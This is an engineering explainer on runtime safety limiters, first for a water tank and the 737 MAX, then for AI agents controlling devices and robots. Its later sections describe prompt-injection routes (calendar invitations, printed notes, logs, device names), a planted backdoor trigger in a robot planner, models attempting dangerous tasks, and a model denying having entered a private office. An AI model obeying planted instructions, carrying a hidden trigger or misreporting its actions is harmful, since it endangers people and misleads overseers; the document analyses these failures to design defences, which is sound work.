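Suppose the owner replaces the tank's nine-line program with a learned one that also reads the staff notes, a pumping plan for the next day and a camera image of the water. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, all well-formed. A check can reject a black image or an old one, but no list of conditions separates the images the program reads correctly from those it misreads, for instance because the sun reflects off the water. Engineers would have little need for a learned program if they could write such a list.

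The safety of a written note or a plan can also depend on circumstances outside it. The note "same as yesterday" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what happened yesterday. If customers draw less water than the planner expected, a plan of 24 hourly valve openings can overflow the tank even though each opening is within range.

The valve command is one number between 0 and 0.02 m³/s, and whether it can cause an overflow depends on the level and a few properties of the tank and valve. An engineer can check it without knowing how the program arrived at it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this check doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify the check again after each update to that controller. It also warns that engineers still need some confidence in the main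 controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model only adjusts goals and constraints in a layer above a fast certified controller and a safety filter.

### Limits on size, rate and repetition

The simplest limiter is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. If a clamp holds the tank's inflow to 0.005 m³/s, the water needs at least 800 seconds to rise from 4.0 m to the rim, instead of 200. But the tank will then run dry if customers draw the full 0.02 m³/s for long enough. A fixed limit stays the same whether the tank is at 2.0 m, where a wide-open valve is harmless, or at 4.9 m.

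A rate limit restricts how fast the command may change. If the valve may move by only 0.001 m³/s each second, a single absurd command has little effect before the next one corrects it. The limit should apply only to opening. If it also applied to closing, a full closure would take 20 seconds instead of 10, and the water would rise 50 mm instead of 25 mm. On the A330, a rate limit that worked in both directions also slowed the return to the true angle.

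When commands are changes instead of positions, limiting each command doesn't limit their combined effect. If each command may open the valve by at most 0.002 m³/s, ten commands in a row can open it fully while each stays within the limit. The limiter therefore has to restrict the resulting position or the sum of all changes since some reference point. Boeing's 737 MAX had no effective limit of this kind.

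### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The FAA (2020) reviewed the design before letting the aircraft type fly again. Its account of the Ethiopian accident relies on preliminary and interim reports because that investigation was still under way.

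The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that makes the column feel heavier by turning the horizontal stabilizer (the adjustable surface at the tail) nose-down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack measured by a single sensor exceeded a threshold.

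A single MCAS command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which takes about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, the next nose-down command came five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If a pilot trimmed back 1.5° after every full command, the stabilizer would be 4° further nose-down after four cycles, even though no single command had exceeded 2.5°. Eventually the pilots couldn't counter the stabilizer with the elevators alone.

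On the Lion Air aircraft, the false angle came from a replacement sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated. Its electrical circuit was sound, so the air data unit marked the readings as valid. A comparison with the sensor on the other side would have exposed the error. The larger design fault was MCAS's authority, or how far it could move the stabilizer in total. Any other fault that produced a lasting high angle reading would have let MCAS move the stabilizer just as far.

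Pilots were expected to limit faulty commands to the stabilizer. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a crew flying the same aircraft had the same problem, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle such a failure, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later. In its review, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

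| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| Repetition | New command five seconds after each reset | One activation until the angle has fallen again |
| Total movement | No limit that preserved control | Stops while the pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone |
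| Computer faults | Some needed a timely response from the pilots | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |

Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is acceptable because the aircraft needs it only in conditions outside normal flight.

Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the limit on total movement ever to take effect, but the restriction to one activation could. If the air data unit detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other, whose readings again cannot be compared with a second sensor's. If that sensor also fails, MCAS issues one nose-down command of at most 2.5° instead of a series.

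### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The 737 MAX limits stop a function that the aircraft can do without. If the main controller itself is the suspect program, something else has to take over. The usual design, called Simplex, combines an unverified main controller, a monitor, and a thoroughly verified fallback controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about 20 years earlier. A switch passes on the main controller's commands until the monitor triggers a change to the fallback.

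The monitor must act while the fallback can still keep the process within its limit. For example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and is 25 m from a wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 m/s. At 30 m/s it hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between the states that satisfy the safety constraint now and the smaller set from which the system can keep satisfying it.

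For the tank, the simplest fallback is to close the inlet, which takes 10 seconds. The water can rise by up to 50 mm in that time. The monitor runs these steps every second:

1. Predict the level one second from now if the valve carries out the main controller's command.
2. Add 50 mm, the most that the water could still rise if the fallback took over at that moment.
3. If the result is at most 4.8 m, pass the command on. Otherwise, close the inlet.

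With the water at 4.747 m, a command for 0.02 m³/s gives 4.747 + 0.005 + 0.050 = 4.802 m, so the fallback takes over. A command for 0.008 m³/s gives 4.799 m and passes. Even if the main controller is hostile, every accepted command leaves the tank in a state from which the fallback still works, so the same choice is available a second later.

This monitor simulates the recovery while the system runs. For a system as simple as the tank, engineers can instead calculate the boundary, a level of 4.75 m, in advance. That calculation is usually impractical for an aircraft over mountains, so the computer has to predict the recovery during flight, and the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

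*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. A second copy of the main controller would be a poor fallback because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, replicated computers remain exposed to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. Similarly, the two identical flight planning systems at NATS both stopped on the same plan.

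Verifying the fallback in advance can be as hard as verifying the main controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace this advance verification. The fallback proposes a recovery path, and the monitor tests the path before the system relies on it. If a later proposal fails the test, the system follows the last path that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The proof does not depend on the neural networks being safe, but it does depend on the model the monitor uses to make predictions.

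### ASTM F3269

The aviation form of Simplex is ASTM standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of manned ones.

The standard describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which must meet the assurance level required by the aircraft's safety assessment. The complex function they supervise may use commercial hardware, car components or software whose source code is unavailable. A manufacturer can also upgrade that function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. A human may take the place of either the complex function or the recovery function. One of the standard's worked examples is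 a machine-learning autopilot.

Without the input manager, the monitor would evaluate commands against unchecked data. The standard leaves hardware and software integration to other processes, so a system can follow it and still run the monitor on a processor that the complex function can block.

### A control barrier function for the tank

Simplex leaves the main controller in full command until the last moment and then removes it completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive exactly in the safe region, and for which the actuator can always satisfy

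dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition lets the system approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets. At the boundary, h can't decrease, so the system can't cross. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and describes applications to cars and walking robots.

For the tank, let h be the remaining height below 4.8 m (in the nine-line program, the same letter stood for the level):

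h = 4.8 − level.

With inflow q and nobody drawing water, which is the worst case, the level rises at q / 4, so

dh/dt = −q / 4.

Choose α(h) = 0.02 × h, with 0.02 per second as the permitted rate of approach. The condition becomes −q / 4 ≥ −0.02 × h, or

q ≤ 4 × 0.02 × h.

| Level | Highest permitted inflow |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.55 m | 0.02 m³/s, the valve's maximum |
| 4.6 m | 0.016 m³/s |
| 4.7 m | 0.008 m³/s |
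| 4.8 m | 0 |

If the main controller keeps commanding the maximum, the gap between the water level and 4.8 m shrinks by about 2% each second. From 4.55 m, the water reaches 4.71 m after 50 seconds and 4.77 m after 100, and it never reaches 4.8 m.

The limiter should change the command as little as necessary, an aim that *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) expresses as minimising the squared difference between the wanted and the actual command. A robot arm with many joints and limits has to solve that optimisation in every cycle. For one valve, a few lines are enough:

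```
limit = 0.08 * (4.8 - level)
if 0 <= wanted <= limit:
    set_valve(wanted)
elif wanted > limit > 0:
    set_valve(limit)
else:
    set_valve(0)         # also if a value is not-a-number
```

The rate of 0.02 per second is a design choice. A lower rate starts to restrict the valve earlier, and a higher one demands a faster valve:

| Rate per second | Limiter starts to act at | Slowest full closure that can keep up |
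|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.30 m | 100 s |
| 0.02 | 4.55 m | 50 s |
| 0.10 | 4.75 m | 10 s |

A rate limit of 0.01 would interfere with ordinary filling to the highest setpoint of 4.5 m. A limit of 0.10 would allow commands that need the valve's full speed, since the valve takes 10 seconds to close. A limit of 0.02 avoids both problems.

This calculation works because the command directly changes how fast the level rises. A car's accelerator changes its speed first and its distance to the wall only afterwards, so if the barrier function h depended on distance alone, the limiter would have nothing to adjust. For the car, h must also include speed.

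### What the guarantee assumes

**A correct model.** Some errors in the model are harmless. If concrete steps inside the tank reduce its cross-section to 3 m² near the top, the water approaches 4.8 m faster but doesn't cross it. Omitting a source of water is more serious. If the closed inlet leaks 0.002 m³/s, the level keeps rising at 0.5 mm/s, and the water goes from 4.8 m to the rim in 400 seconds even though the limiter commands zero inflow the whole time.

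Hobbs and colleagues handle such disturbances by adding their largest possible value to the condition. For the leak, the limit becomes q ≤ 0.08 × h − 0.002, which reaches zero at a level of 4.775 m. Above that level, no valve position satisfies the condition, which shows that the tank needs an overflow pipe or a second valve.

A limiter works only if the actuator responds to its commands. If the valve sticks fully open when the water is at 4.6 m, the limiter's command of 0.016 m³/s has no effect, and the water reaches the rim in 80 seconds. Comparing the inlet meter reading with the command reveals the fault, but only another valve can stop the water.

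The limiter works only if the level reading is true. If the sensor is stuck at 3.0 m, the limiter calculates a limit of 0.08 × 1.8 = 0.144 m³/s, seven times what the valve can admit, so it passes every command while the tank fills. An attacker can cause the same failure by forging the level reading, without attacking the limiter.

The 0.2 m between 4.8 m and the rim determines how large an error the limiter can tolerate. If the sensor sticks while the inlet is fully open, the cumulative-sum test raises its alarm well within that margin, but a drift of 0.6 mm/s exceeds the margin before the alarm is raised. A sensor that a technician has refitted 0.3 m out of position never triggers the test, because the test responds only to changes. The miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a similar fault. The separately wired float switch at 4.8 m protects against both the drift and the misplaced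 sensor.

The limiter should also allow for the reading's age by adding 5 mm to the level for every second since the sensor measured it. At the 10-second age limit, this correction lowers the permitted inflow for a 4.6 m reading from 0.016 to 0.012 m³/s.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best flight evidence Hobbs and colleagues give is from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The pilot is the unverified main controller. The computer continually predicts the path of one fixed recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and compares it with a terrain map. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the computer flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

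In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and around the third call Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. To find out when an intervention would feel late enough to pilots, researchers in 1995 had them dive at the ground and start the recovery when they became uncomfortable. Under the resulting rule, a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

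The 2016 recovery shows that the arrangement can work in a real emergency, but a single rescue is little evidence of how often it fails. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%. If a pilot gets into a fatal dive once in 100,000 hours and the system prevents 98% of the crashes, one crash still happens every 5 million hours. That is a large gain for a fighter pilot, but commercial aviation accepts a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion hours. A learned autopilot with the same error rate and the same backup would fail about 200 times too often to meet that standard.

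### Lost performance, faulty switching and missing safe states

Limiters are often more cautious than the process requires. Calculated safe regions tend to be smaller than the real ones, especially for complicated systems, so the limiter keeps the main controller out of some states that are safe. This doesn't affect the tank, because its highest setpoint is 50 mm below the level at which the limiter starts to act. Where it does matter, simulating the recovery during operation usually lets the controller use more of the safe region. Auto GCAS also offers pilots a second mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Operators who can choose the margin may choose badly, but staff may switch off a limiter that is too cautious, which removes its protection entirely.

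Switching between controllers can also cause faults. Suppose Simplex closes the tank's inlet valve at 4.75 m while customers are drawing water. A second later the level has dropped a few millimetres, so the main controller regains control and reopens the valve. This cycle repeats until the valve wears out. Returning control only below a lower level, such as 4.6 m, prevents this rapid cycling because the level takes at least 30 seconds to fall that far. The barrier function avoids the problem by reducing the flow gradually. With either method, the main controller needs feedback on which command the valve actually received. Otherwise its slow correction for a low level keeps growing while the limiter restricts the valve, and the controller then commands too much inflow.

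A smooth limiter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filters that bring a system to rest in the wrong place, let it travel away without bound, or trap it in an endless cycle. A robot whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of it. Stopping there meets the limiter's safety requirement, so engineers have to check for such outcomes separately, and a planner has to find another route.

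The limiter may also be wrong. If the F-16's navigation unit failed and the computer had up and down reversed, the recovery would fly the aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the units it depends on and does not intervene when one has failed. The tank needs the opposite response. Without a trustworthy level reading, the inlet has to close once the hold time runs out. An engineer has to decide for each system whether a wrong intervention or a missing one is worse. Like a separation kernel, the monitor and switch need the highest integrity level in the system, so they have to stay simple.

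The hardest objection to answer is that some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues reply that a safe state can be a repeating path, such as a holding circle for an aircraft or an orbit that keeps a spacecraft clear of its neighbour. This works only while the fuel lasts, so the monitor has to include the remaining fuel in the state it tracks. For the tank, while the level reading is good, the old line 6 without the forecast and with a fixed setpoint of 4.0 m is a better fallback than closing the inlet, because it keeps the supply running. The inlet needs to close only if the reading fails.

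Limits can also conflict. An aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace may be able to avoid only one of these. One experimental design deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, even if this means crossing the airspace boundary. A single limiter that accounts for both threats can find a better manoeuvre when one exists, but it costs more to develop. For cases where none exists, engineers have to rank the hazards in advance.

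## Finding the paths from outside content to an AI agent's physical actions

The tank's limiter can prevent an overflow whichever program commands the valve, because the water level determines which commands are safe. Many things that AI agents operate have no measurement that can do this. The command to open a window, for example, is safe or dangerous depending on who wanted it open. An engineer therefore needs to know which outside content can make an agent issue a command. Backward tracing still works, but there are far more paths to trace in an agent that runs on a language model than in the tank's nine lines.

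### How text becomes a tool call

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words coded as numbers. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Images enter the same sequence after an encoder has converted them. The model alone can only produce output of this kind. It becomes an agent when other software acts on some of that output:

1. The software assembles the input: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and the conversation so far.
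2. The model writes a continuation. If part of it has the agreed format, the software treats that part as a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each parameter.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the input.
4. The model continues from the longer input until it writes an answer without a tool call.

Suppose the tank's owner installs an agent that staff can ask to fill the tank. It can read the level, the staff notes, a calendar and a camera image, and it has one tool that moves water:

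```
fill(flow, seconds)      # opens the inlet for a set time
  flow:     number from 0 to 0.02, in m³/s
  seconds:  whole number from 1 to 3600
```

The nine-line program only saved the staff note, so the note's wording could not open the valve. An agent receives the note and the developer's instructions as tokens in the same sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But that weighting is a learned tendency, and nothing enforces it the way memory protection keeps one program out of another's data.

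Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in what a model reads. It is direct if the planted text or image is in the request itself, and indirect if it is in something the agent looks up while working.

So in the trace, every source the agent reads can influence every tool it can call. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, reading a single staff note would lower the grade of everything the agent does afterwards, including its next call to `fill`.

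### The entry points

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Anyone who can type or speak to the agent | "Top the tank up a little" |
| Document | Its author and everyone who can edit it | The valve's manual |
| Calendar entry | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | A maintenance appointment |
| Sign in view of the camera | Anyone who can enter the room | A notice taped beside the tank |
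| Device name | Whoever sets up the device | The name of a new pump in the device list |
| Log text | Every program that writes to the log, and sometimes strangers | A record of failed logins |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | An update that changes a default value |
| Message from another agent | That agent, and the authors of everything it has read | A summary of tomorrow's demand |

Device names and log text are easy to miss because people rarely think of them as messages. A log of failed logins often records the user name entered, so a stranger without a password can put text where the agent will later read it.

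Many agents also save information between conversations, so an instruction planted in a document can take effect weeks after the document is gone, much as line 8 of the tank's program carries an old level into later cycles.

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in the language model that planned a mobile robot's tasks. When a request to cut an apple ended with two particular letters, the robot brought a plastic knife down on a plastic hand instead. Inspecting the input would not have revealed the danger, because the two letters are meaningless except as a trigger in the altered model.

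### A valid call that overflows the tank

A tool's schema lists its parameters, their types and sometimes their limits. The software can reject a call that doesn't match the schema, but a matching call can still be dangerous. For example, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on a public competition, describes a tool that deletes all calendar events between two dates. Two dates a century apart have the right format and would empty the calendar.

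At the tank, `fill(flow=0.02, seconds=600)` is valid. It adds 12 m³, which raises the water by 3 m if nobody is drawing any. A tank at 1.5 m ends up at 4.5 m, the highest permitted setpoint. A tank at 4.0 m overflows after 200 seconds. Three different failures could produce this call with the water at 4.0 m:

- **The model obeys outside content.** A planted staff note calls for ten minutes at full flow.
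- **The model invents or mistakes a parameter.** The operator asks it to top the tank up a little, without giving an amount, and the model supplies 600 seconds.
- **Perception reports something false.** The operator asks for 4.5 m, and the model misreads the camera image as showing 1.5 m. It then correctly calculates (4.5 − 1.5) × 4 / 0.02 = 600 seconds.

An engineer can tell the three cases apart afterwards by looking for the source of the 600. In the first case, it is in the note. In the second, it is nowhere in the input. In the third, it follows from an incorrect level. The engineer needs a complete record of the input because the call is identical in all three cases.

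The second failure can happen without an attacker, and a tool's design can hide it. In *From Tapping to Hopping* (2026), which gives phone agents direct links into apps, the tool for creating a calendar event uses the current time if the model leaves out the start time, and no error appears. If `fill` had an optional start time with the same default, a fill planned for 2 a.m. would start immediately if the agent left the time out. *MintAct* (2026) instructs its agent not to guess function names or parameters. Its developers evidently expected guessing, but the instruction doesn't show how often it happens.

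### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, made Google's Gemini assistant operate household devices by sending its user a calendar invitation. The assistant ran on models of the time, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, phone apps and home devices. The attack took this path:

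1. The attacker sends an invitation with a planted instruction in its title.
2. The user asks the assistant about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent returns the titles to the orchestrator.
4. The user makes an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant.
5. The orchestrator starts the home agent, which switches on the boiler, opens the windows or turns on the lights.

Google had restricted communication between the agents so that only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent shared its output but not the rest of its working text. The attack broke neither rule, because the title was part of the output the user had asked for and the orchestrator had permission to start the home agent. The attack also waited for the user's reply, which makes the cause harder to trace because anyone reading the log finds a genuine user message just before the boiler starts.

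The paper counts 14 attack scenarios, although it infers some of them, such as a self-spreading email, from the others. It rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, which is a judgement and not a success rate. The likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs. It leaves out how often an attack works, so one that succeeds once in fifty attempts can score the same as one that always succeeds.

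According to Cybernews' *Your smart home can now be hacked by a Google Calendar event*, the devices were in an apartment in Tel Aviv. Cybernews also says the attack needed no user interaction, but in the paper the user has to ask about events and then reply. The researchers demonstrated the attack on real equipment, using only their own accounts.

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google's June statement lists user confirmation for sensitive actions, better handling of suspicious links, and programs that detect planted instructions. Google says it tested these defences internally against the original attacks and many variations, but it gives no figures. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos that show an attack switching on a boiler.

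### Printed notes in front of a camera

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, measured how often planted text changes a plan. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and placed a printed note among them. Each model received a photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and replied with a plan for a robot arm. The attack succeeded if the plan matched the note's aim. The ranges cover three versions of the operator's command:

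| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claim of authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

A note with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command already contained a rule it could replace. More detailed instructions can therefore make an agent easier to mislead. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so in those cases the model had processed the note and prioritized it over the operator's command.

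The researchers think Qwen's rates were low because it overlooked text in the scene, and they warn that a more conspicuous note might work better. But Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks, so overlooked text doesn't explain all of the failures.

The study's 5,670 trials cover only 567 different combinations of model, photograph and command, each repeated ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly constant. No robot arm carried out the plans.

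The Brighter Side of News' *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots* reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University found similar weaknesses beyond sorting tasks, in models that control vehicles and robots.

### Several robots in a simulated kitchen

When several robots share a model, text meant for one can change what another does. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) on LLaMAR, a research program that plans household tasks for several robots, using OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. The robots worked in AI2-THOR's simulated kitchen on chores such as putting bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge.

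The planted text pursued one of two harmful goals. One was to break a mug and an egg. The other was a four-step sequence that ends with a knife in a closed microwave. The text entered either through the task description or through a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. For a single robot, these are the average shares of harmful steps completed, over the three styles of text that the researchers tried on both goals:

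| Harmful goal | Through the task description | Through the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Break two objects | 57% | 63% |
| Four-step sequence | 45% | 15% |

A notice on the wall worked as well as tampering with the task for causing simple damage, but much less well for the longer sequence. The researchers say this is because the planning module doesn't read the observations and so keeps the robot on its chore. But later in the paper, the same module turns planted observations into harmful subtasks, so this explanation is doubtful.

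In 44 of the 80 single-robot runs, the robot achieved at least part of the harmful goal and failed at its chore. In another ten, it achieved at least part of the harmful goal and also completed the chore, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have noticed nothing. The simulator executed almost every harmful action the model requested, so there was effectively no check between the model and the machine.

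In tests with two robots, text planted in the first robot's observations made the second robot take harmful actions in all five runs, although the second robot's own observations were clean. Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first. This pattern is consistent with the model tending to give harmful work to the second robot wherever the text enters. The researchers give a more complicated explanation, that the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it encounters the second robot's text. That can't be right, because both robots' observations are in a single input, and a model processes the whole input before it writes anything.

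Five runs are also very few. If the true rate were 55%, five out of five would still happen about 5% of the time. When the researchers repeated this condition, the second robot misbehaved in only three of five runs. They inserted the text directly, without a camera that might misread it, so they call their rates an upper bound. The simulated physics is also crude, since a robot could still slice an egg it had already broken.

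Neither the printed-note study nor the kitchen study reports a response from the models' makers.

### Dangerous requests and false images

Dangerous instructions can also come openly from the user. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports on RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by the company Robocurve in which models controlled real robot arms. The models were asked to do things such as put a screwdriver into a toaster or pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Apart from a task involving stabbing a baby doll, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the requested task in 158 of 160 trials. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, and Astra never refused it on safety grounds. Resisting planted instructions would not have prevented these attempts, because the requests came from the user.

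Robocurve then altered what the models saw in its RoboSpoof test. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes how five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two robot arms using three cameras. The models were given five dangerous tasks and shown original images, blurred images, or images altered to make the danger look harmless, with the doll changed to an apple and the toaster to a pot. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that, in 300 trials with each kind of image, the models attempted the tasks 81 times with the original images, 263 times with blurred ones and 291 times with altered ones.

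The highest figure is the least surprising, because a careful person who saw only an apple would also have used the knife. The result for blurred images is more worrying, because the models went ahead in 88% of trials even though they could no longer tell what was in front of them. An engineer who tests an agent only with sharp images will miss this failure.

Models can also misunderstand a scene that nobody has altered. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), part of a research programme run by Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another situation, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in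 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. An agent's own account is therefore a poor substitute for a log of its tool calls. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in everyday use.

### How much of the evidence involves real equipment

| Test | What moved | Planted text | Amount of evidence |
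|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations | Real household devices | Yes | Demonstrations, no success rates |
| Printed notes | Nothing, though the photographs were real | Yes | 5,670 trials |
| Kitchen robots | Simulated robots | Yes | 252 runs |
| Altered planning model | Real robot with a plastic knife and hand | Trigger letters | Demonstration |
| RoboHarm | Real arms | No | 300 trials |
| RoboSpoof | Real arms | No | 900 trials |
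| Claude models | Simulated robot | No | 100 simulations for each rate quoted |

None of these is a recorded attack or accident. The two tests with the most trials on real arms didn't use planted text. The printed-note and kitchen studies used planted text and measured how often it worked, but moved no real equipment. The calendar study showed that planted text can move real devices, but didn't measure how often it succeeds. Multiplying a success rate from one of these studies by the damage shown in another therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of the risk.

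### Whether the model or the machine is at fault

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, discuss three answers. One blames the language model, which planted text or a hidden trigger can misdirect. Another blames the physical system, with its sensors, actuators and timing. The survey argues that neither explains many of the failures, which come from mismatches between the two. It gives four reasons:

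- An action can make sense in language and still be physically unsafe.
- The same action can have very different results in different physical states.
- Small errors grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement.
- Steps that are safe one at a time can be unsafe together.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reach a similar view in another survey and state that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. The agreement of two surveys is weak support, because both interpret other people's experiments. A better test is to ask which single change would have prevented each outcome:

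| Outcome | Model ignores planted instructions | Model understands the scene correctly | Limiter checks the physical command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation opens the windows | Prevents it | No effect | No effect, because opening is a normal command |
| Notice makes a robot break a mug | Prevents it | Helps if the notice gives a false reason | Helps only if it recognises the action as damage |
| Robot stabs a doll that looks like an apple | No effect | Prevents many cases, but not all | Helps only if it has its own view of the scene |
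| Robot brings a toddler a knife | No effect | Probably prevents it | Helps only if it recognises toddlers and knives |
| `fill` runs for 600 seconds from 4.0 m | Prevents it if a note caused the call | Prevents it if a misread level caused the call | Prevents it in every case |

The calendar attack supports the first answer better than the survey's own. The boiler and the windows worked normally, and force, friction and timing played no part. The model followed instructions in strangers' invitations, but this became a physical problem only because someone had connected that text to the windows. That connection is a design decision, which an engineer can reverse without improving the model.

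The altered images support the second answer, since false sensor data would mislead any controller. The toddler and knife example supports the survey most strongly, because the same models behaved well when they only had to discuss the situation. Someone who blames the model could still argue that a model with better vision would have left the knife where it was. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it changed the task from discussing to acting without testing better perception separately.

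A limiter that reads the current level every second can account for a tank's changing state, so the survey goes too far when it concludes that different physical states make checks before execution fundamentally insufficient. The conclusion does hold for a fixed list of safe actions, which would have to include the 600-second call for a tank at 1.5 m and exclude it for one at 4.0 m. The survey's last two reasons aren't specific to AI. On the 737 MAX, which involved no language model, a single false reading led to repeated commands that were dangerous together.

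The dispute matters most for harms that can't be expressed as physical quantities. A limiter can calculate how much more water a tank will hold, but it can't determine from a knife's weight and speed whether the person receiving it is a cook or a toddler. A check on the command to hand over the knife needs information about what the objects are, who asked for the action and which content led to it.

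## Checking an AI agent's commands before a tool or machine executes them

How thoroughly an agent's commands need to be checked depends first on what the agent is allowed to do. If it only suggests a setpoint to the tank's operator, a planted note can at worst lead it to give bad advice, but if it sets the valve itself, the same note can lead it to change the flow of water.

### The model's role

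| Role | At the tank | What still holds if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Suggests a setpoint, which the operator types in | Everything the controller guaranteed before |
| Adjusts bounded parameters of a proven controller | Sends a setpoint from 0.5 to 4.5 m | The controller's guarantees for every setpoint in that range |
| Selects from fixed actions | Chooses "fill to 3 m", "fill to 4 m" or "close the inlet" | Each action is safe on its own, but the choice may be wrong |
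| Commands the actuator | Sets the inflow | Only what the command limiter enforces |

A language model may take 30 seconds to answer, and the water can rise 150 mm in that time. The delay hardly matters if the model only chooses the setpoint, because the controller compares the setpoint with a new level reading every second. If the model never answers, the controller keeps using the old setpoint. A model that sets the inflow directly acts on an outdated level reading, and if it stops answering, the valve stays in its last position.

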